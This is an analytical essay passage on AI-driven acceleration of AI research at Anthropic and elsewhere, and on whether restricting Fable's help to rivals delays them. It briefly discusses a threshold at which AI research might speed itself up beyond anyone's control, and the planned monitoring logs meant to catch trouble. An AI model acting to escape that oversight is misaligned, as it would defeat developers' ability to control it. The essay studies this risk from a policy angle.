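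Even a long time horizon may give only a modest speed-up. Suppose an engineer hands a 27-hour task to a model and spends three hours checking the result. If the model fails half the time and the engineer then does the task by hand, the task takes an average of 16.5 hours of the engineer's time, which makes the engineer 1.6 times as fast. The gain would be larger if the model could try again or if a program could do the checking.

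Models are weaker where success is harder to check. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in benchmark scores. The three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

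These results support Anthropic's choice of what to restrict. Kernels and training infrastructure are engineering work that a program can check, so a strong model can probably help a rival more with them than with choosing what to research. But the rival's researchers still have to make those choices, which limits how much the model can speed up their work.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

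Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its own work rose during 2026, but its early evidence was poor. Its February *Risk Report* relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that research could speed up a lot before AI could automate all of it.

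METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because it had other evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic reported a meaningful speed-up in its work, but mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR tried the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

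For its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic used a new test called CoBench, which thezvi describes. A model must find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, less than Mythos Preview's 54.8%, while the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench is closer to real research than a standard programming test, but diagnosing a known problem is still easier to check than choosing which problem to work on.

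According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

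The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

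That estimate applies to "well-specified tasks". If models have improved less at work that is hard to specify or check, overall progress has sped up by less than the estimate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

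The result also depends on counting models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

METR thinks AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but is very unsure. At that share, if the overall pace doubled, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. If the pace tripled, AI alone made progress 2.6 times as fast, well above the threshold. AI also gave some help in the earlier period, so comparing with no AI at all would give somewhat higher figures.

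Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on Epoch's index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around when developers began training reasoning models. Most of METR's baseline comes after that change, so the change can't explain the later acceleration that METR found. But it does show that a new training method can nearly double the rate of progress without AI doing much of the research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

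METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic gives nearly the same reason for restricting Claude. The reason may be good in both cases, but the redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking the evidence that would best support the restriction. METR saw that evidence and still considered the true figure very uncertain.

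### A different result at Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If all changes took equal work, and AI did the other 12% without human help but didn't speed up the rest, coding would be 1.14 times as fast.

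In an interview published on November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He could be right even if overall progress is only slightly faster, and the interview also covers a period after the October report. The October finding is better evidence because Google based it on a measured trend. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can divide the same progress among more models.

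| Company | Date | Who made the estimate | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Its own staff | "Well short" of a doubling due to AI |
| Anthropic | August 2026, public version | Its own staff | Significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |
| Anthropic | August 2026, private version | Its own staff | Just under twice as fast, possibly more |
| Anthropic | September 2026, Opus 5.5 system card | Its own staff | At least 1.5 times as fast |
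| Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Its own staff | No significant speed-up |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | An outside evaluator | About twice as fast, probably mostly due to AI |

These estimates aren't strictly comparable. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR and Google compared recent progress with an earlier trend. The companies also use different indexes. Still, Google had some of the world's best models and plenty of chips, but it didn't detect the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If both findings are right, access to a strong model isn't enough to greatly speed up a developer.

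A rival that buys access to Fable would probably gain less than Anthropic does from its own models. Anthropic's staff can use unreleased models such as Model 2, and they have tools and data suited to their work. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies also run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public use. A well-funded rival could buy far more computing power than an ordinary customer, but METR's twofold estimate is still better treated as a likely upper limit on how much Fable helps a rival than as a typical figure.

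### Below the threshold, but restricted

Anthropic could restrict Fable 5 and also judge it well below its threshold for automated research without contradicting itself, because even a moderate speed-up is useful to a rival. If a model makes a rival 1.3 times as fast, a 12-month project takes a little over nine months. A company could reasonably object to helping a careless competitor finish almost three months sooner.

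The threshold also serves as a warning of a different danger, that AI research speeds itself up until no one can control it. A model could be too weak to create that danger but strong enough to help a developer with weaker safeguards.

By November the position had changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the assessment, thought they looked to have crossed it (quoted by Mowshowitz). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

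If AI is now close to doubling the pace of AI development at Anthropic, the company has a better reason to worry about acceleration than it had in June. But it also has more to do itself, because it plans to complete certain protections by the time its models reach that threshold. These include ambitious security research and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. thezvi thought in August that the company was not close to finishing all of this. Declaring the threshold crossed would therefore be a much greater burden on Anthropic than restricting rivals' use of Claude. An outside body should decide whether the threshold has been crossed, or at least see all the evidence.

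### How large an effect would justify the restriction

Even if AI doubles a rival's pace, the restriction doesn't remove all of that speedup, because the rival can still use Fable for unrestricted work and Opus 5 answers the flagged requests. The delay depends on how much of the rival's time goes to restricted tasks and how much longer those tasks take with Opus 5, the weaker model.

The table shows the delay to a project that would take a year with Fable's full help. The delay would be this long if every restricted request were flagged, the rival had nothing better than Opus 5, and the rest of the project had to wait for the restricted tasks. All three assumptions make the delay longer than it would probably be in practice.

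| Share of the year spent on restricted tasks | Tasks take 1.1 times as long with Opus 5 | 1.5 times as long | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days | 9 days | 18 days |
| 10% | 4 days | 18 days | 37 days |
| 30% | 11 days | 55 days | 110 days |

In the earlier example of a leader and a rival, losing the strongest model made all of the rival's work take 25% longer. The actual restriction covers only some tasks. To slow the rival's work by the same amount overall, it would have to make those tasks take 3.5 times as long if they filled 10% of the rival's time, or 1.8 times as long if they filled 30%.

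Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 on restricted work. The nearest public evidence is the June test of speeding up a small language model's training. On average, Mythos 5's code ran 70 times as fast as the original, and code from Opus 4.8, then the fallback, ran 33 times as fast. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, but its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, which averaged a 51-fold speedup. An engineer who told Opus 4.8 to keep going could therefore have closed part of the gap with Mythos 5. Opus 5 is also better than Opus 4.8.

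The test measures how fast the finished code runs, not how long the engineer takes to write it. Slow code can lose a frontier developer more time than slow engineering does. If a worse kernel made every training run 5% longer, a developer that trained all year would lose about 18 days, even if its engineers had written the kernel quickly. But a large company could prevent much of this loss by having its own specialists improve the few kernels that matter most.

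A delay of a few days a year would not justify the restriction. It is too short for useful safety work, and it would have to outweigh mistaken flags, lost trust and the harm to open research. A delay of a month or more could be worth having if it mostly slowed careless developers. Based on the figures in the table, a delay that long would require restricted tasks to take up a large part of the rival's time or Opus 5 to be much slower at them. Both are possible, but nobody has publicly shown either to be true.

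Shorter delays would matter more if advances in AI research began to speed up further research. If developers came to make a year's worth of today's progress every month, a rival 18 days behind would be about seven months behind by today's standards. Anthropic could therefore have a reasonable case for building and testing the classifier before it needs one, even if the present effect is small.

A large speedup would not settle the argument, though, because the restriction would then also hinder a university or an open-model project more if it does the same work.

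## Whether one company's restriction can hold rivals back

A rival that can't use Fable to work on a kernel or a training cluster will use the next best tool. The restriction slows the rival only to the extent that Fable is better than that tool, and only for as long as it stays better. In December 2026 rivals have several good tools available, so the restriction probably slows most developers only a little.

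### What a rival can use instead

The closest substitute is Anthropic's own Opus 5. In the apps, it answers the requests that the classifiers flag, and any customer can select it from the start.

A rival can also turn to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 models, which have no announced limit of this kind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on its index, and Opus 5.5 scored 58. By that measure, a company that lost Fable 5.1 could have switched to OpenAI or Google without losing performance. But using their models to build a competing one would have broken their terms of service.

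Developers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. A developer that runs the model on its own chips doesn't need an account or have to send its code to anyone, and it can train the model further on its own code.

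The best open-weight model in December is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distillation. It scored 55 on the same index, at half the price of Opus 5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Fable 5.1 and was 93 days behind on December 3. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

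The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Anyone can download it, and it scores about as well overall as Fable 5, the model Anthropic first restricted in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on this measure when its weights came out, less than five months after Fable 5's release.

Some other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private figure may be the better guide here, because a kernel for an unfamiliar chip is also a problem the model hasn't seen. But the open-weight GLM-5.2 wrote a much faster megakernel than GPT-5.5 on KernelBench-Mega, so an open-weight model can be better at a particular task even when it is weaker overall.

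### An estimate of the delay

Suppose a rival's whole development effort would go 1.3 times as fast with Fable as without AI, and 1.2 times as fast with the best substitute. Suppose also that a substitute as good as Fable arrives after three months. In those three months, the rival does work that would take 3.6 months without AI, instead of 3.9. With the new substitute, it needs about a week to make up the difference.

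The rival's loss is the difference in pace multiplied by the months until an equal substitute arrives. The table applies this to four situations, using assumed speeds. If every leading closed developer restricts its models, the rival has to rely on open-weight models, which I assume help a little less, and less still if they are a year behind.

| Who restricts | Time until an equal substitute | Pace with the best substitute | Ordinary progress lost |
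|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | 3 months | 1.2 | 0.3 months |
| Every leading closed developer | 3 months | 1.15 | 0.45 months |
| Anthropic alone | 12 months | 1.2 | 1.2 months |
| Every leading closed developer | 12 months | 1.1 | 2.4 months |

How far open-weight models lag matters more than how many companies restrict the use of their models. When the lag is three months, having every other leading developer join the restriction delays the rival by only another 0.15 months, or four to five days.

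These losses are for a single restricted model. If Anthropic released a better restricted model each time the substitutes caught up, the rival would stay behind, and a lasting difference of 0.1 would set it back 1.2 months of ordinary progress every year. That handicap would be real but small compared with the gaps that already separate many developers.

The assumed difference between 1.3 and 1.2 probably overstates the restriction's effect, because Anthropic restricts only some tasks. But both speeds could be too low. If Fable doubled the rival's pace and the substitute made it 1.7 times as fast, three months of restriction would set the rival back by 0.9 months of ordinary progress, which it could make up in about two weeks.

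The estimate fits a developer that buys most of its AI help from others, unlike OpenAI or Google.

### Chinese developers and access to Claude

Chinese developers are the most important test, because Anthropic named foreign adversaries as its main target. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, as saying that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now to use Anthropic's latest model" to speed up their own development. Chan thought Fable 5's limits were much harder to get around than Anthropic's earlier ban on use in China.

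Developers in China had got around that ban. Besides the accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation, proxy services known as "transfer stations" resell Claude on Taobao and Telegram for as little as a tenth of the list price, according to Oxford China Policy Lab research cited by The Next Web.

Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes how the company used Claude to test websites that its own model had built. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code read the source code, clicked through each site and decided whether it worked. Z.ai compared 130 of these verdicts with those of human experts, who agreed with Claude on 94% of them. The company also chose mathematics and science problems for training by keeping those that its previous model rarely solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

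Chan is right that a new proxy account doesn't get a request past a classifier, but "nearly impossible" is an overstatement. Anthropic's list of restricted tasks doesn't include testing a website or most of the other programming a developer needs. A Chinese company with a proxy account could probably use Fable for all of this, and use Opus 5 or an open-weight model for its kernels.

Events since June don't settle how much Chinese developers have lost. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts in July thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Chinese companies then released no major flagship model for more than two months. The commentator She Zongming (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "Chinese models went quiet for two months. Has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that many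 people blamed the lull on tighter American defences against distillation. Some concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying all along.

Moonshot ended the lull in late October by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7 on a test of coding agents, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4. She Zongming treats this as a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, and Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes in model design. The release shows that Moonshot could still improve after the defences tightened, but not that it improved as fast as it would have otherwise, or that it used no data collected earlier. Two-month gaps between flagship models are common, so the lull doesn't prove that the defences worked either. All of this evidence concerns distillation more than help with engineering.

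### Did Z.ai train GLM-5 on Huawei chips?

Chinese developers have less need of Claude's help with kernels if they can already train strong models on Chinese chips, and press reports about Z.ai suggest that they can. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family, which includes GLM-5.2, on roughly 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, using Huawei's MindSpore software and no Nvidia hardware.

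Z.ai's own documents don't show that GLM-5 was trained on Chinese chips. In its paper *GLM-5*, the company writes that it adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend, Moore Threads and Cambricon. But the section on that work covers running the finished model, which involved compressing it to fit on one Ascend machine, writing kernels and scheduling users' requests. The section on training infrastructure names no chip.

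According to the report, Z.ai tried several versions of an operation that picks the highest-scoring entries from a list during reinforcement learning, and the versions written in CUDA made the model much worse within a few steps. CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, so Z.ai probably ran at least some of these experiments on Nvidia chips, although some Chinese chips can run translated CUDA code.

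News coverage from the launch in February matches the technical report. Reuters wrote that Z.ai had used Chinese chips "for inference", and Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI launches new model better at coding, learning* (2026) describes "deep inference adaptation". A post on Hugging Face, *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model* (2026), attributes the claim about training to Reuters but adds that Z.ai had not confirmed it. The claim may have begun as a misreading of "inference".

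It may also have come from a different model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model* reports that Z.ai announced in January that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. Z.ai was therefore willing to publicise training on Huawei chips when it had done so. That could also explain why Ríos and colleagues found Ascend in the training documents of Zhipu but no other notable developer.

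The record for GLM-5.2 is similar. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists no training hardware and refers readers to the GLM-5 report. GMT8 Press's coverage of the launch mentions Chinese chips only for running the model.

The figure of 100,000 chips is oddly high. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. If each chip performed 100 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would finish the training in about eight days. A company with that many chips could have trained a much larger model. Z.ai might have used most of them for experiments or for serving customers, but a news report isn't enough evidence for the figure.

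Chinese chips can do some training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the parameters of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4. Pretraining a frontier model entirely on Ascend would be a much bigger achievement, and no document from Z.ai shows that the company pretrained GLM-5 this way.

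The work Z.ai did document matters more for Anthropic's restriction, because it shows that Chinese developers could write good kernels for Ascend chips without Fable. By February, four months before Fable 5 came out, Z.ai's engineers and their partners had written several custom kernels, including one that fuses 13 small operations. They still had plenty left to do. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that Ascend's version of a popular program for serving models matches only some features of the Nvidia version. Help from a strong model could speed up the remaining work.

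### Pushing rivals to build their own

A restriction can also make rivals stronger by giving them a reason to replace what they have lost. Ng made this argument about chips, and his letter in The Batch adds that the United States worked harder to find its own supply of rare-earth minerals when China threatened its access to them.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chip production sped up as US export controls tightened, and argues that scarcity encouraged Chinese developers to design more efficient models. The timing doesn't show that the controls caused the increase in production, because China already wanted its own chip industry and rising demand for AI would have encouraged it anyway. Still, a Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei and to improve Huawei's software.

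Even a small, lasting gain in a rival's pace could outweigh a short delay. In the first example, the rival lost 0.3 months of progress. If the restriction also led it to build better tools that permanently raised its pace from 1.3 to 1.32, it would recover the loss in 15 months and then move ahead of where it would have been without the restriction.

Anthropic's restriction probably creates less of this pressure than chip controls do. Chinese companies already knew they couldn't depend on Claude, because Anthropic had barred them from it altogether. Other rivals can switch to a different model in a day, so they have little reason to spend years building one. They are more likely to move their work to open-weight models, which would give the makers of those models more users and feedback. Anthropic would also lose information, because it can check requests to Opus 5 for signs of misuse but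 can't do the same for requests to a copy of Kimi on a rival's own computers.

### How the restriction compares with chip export controls

Export controls and Anthropic's restriction on kernels both limit how much computing a developer can do. Export controls reduce the number and quality of the chips it can buy, while the restriction on kernels, if it covers Ascend, makes it harder to get more work out of the chips it has.

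People get round both chip bans and restrictions on Claude. Some Chinese companies reportedly obtain banned chips illegally, just as others buy Claude from resellers. But a smuggler has to move every chip physically, and each chip can do only one job at a time. A kernel is a file, so once one company has a good one for Ascend, whether from Claude or from its own engineers, it can give copies to every other user of the chip.

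Export controls also have far more legal force than Anthropic's restriction. Wilfully violating them is a crime in the United States, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. They bind every American supplier and can cover chips made abroad with American technology. Z.ai has been on the US government's Entity List since January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell it Nvidia's advanced chips. Anthropic can enforce its restriction only by closing accounts or suing, and the restriction doesn't bind other AI companies. Chip controls would be similarly limited if they applied only to Nvidia.

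This is the main reason to expect a smaller effect. China has had few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that developers trained over 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. This estimate comes from supporters of the export controls who are arguing to keep them, but even a much smaller effect would exceed the few weeks of delay in most rows of the table above.

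Tom's Hardware concludes from GLM-5.2 that the controls have "evidently failed" to prevent a strong Chinese model. That conclusion depends on the unsupported claim that Z.ai trained the model on Huawei chips. If Z.ai trained it partly on Nvidia chips, the controls failed in a different way, because a company can make good use of chips it already had or could still get.

A private rule has some advantages over government regulation. Anthropic changed its safeguard within days, while a government usually takes months to revise a regulation. Anthropic can also restrict American rivals, which export controls mostly don't affect. But a company subject to export controls can apply for a licence, and elected officials can change the law, while a developer that objects to Anthropic's classifier has to persuade Anthropic.

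### What a joint restriction would need

Anthropic could close off some of the substitutes only with the help of the companies that sell them. OpenAI, Google and any other company with a comparable model would have to restrict the same tasks, because rivals would switch to any company that did not. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as frontier development and how to handle flagged requests. If one company sent flagged requests to a model nearly as good as its best, the others' stricter rules would achieve little.

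Each company would also be tempted to relax its classifier to win the customers that the others turned away. The companies could check on one another by sending test requests, much as outsiders already test for false positives, but they could not easily detect a private exemption for a large customer.

Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle. Moonshot would have no reason to join an agreement aimed at Chinese developers, and nobody can recall the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. A joint restriction would start to have an effect only if open-weight models fell well behind, and for that to happen the companies would have to discourage American firms such as Amazon and Nvidia from publishing new ones. That would be a much larger step than adding a classifier, and would harm many people who have no plans to build a frontier model.

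American companies and agencies have already acted in parallel against distillation. She Zongming lists actions over the summer and autumn by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, new accusations from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its own efforts. Companies that face the same fraud can each respond without agreeing on whom to serve, and sharing details of fraudulent accounts is far more limited than a joint refusal to help competitors.

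The competition problem would be much worse if frontier AI companies jointly refused to let their models help build rival systems. Members would lose little because each has its own frontier model, while outsiders would lose the best help from all of them at once. Anthropic's best defence of its present restriction is that rivals can go elsewhere, which a joint restriction would be meant to prevent. The law also treats agreements between competitors far more strictly than one company's refusal to deal.

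A government could avoid part of this problem by imposing the rule itself, since the companies would then be obeying the law instead of a private agreement. Courts could also review the rule. It still wouldn't reach models that people have already downloaded.
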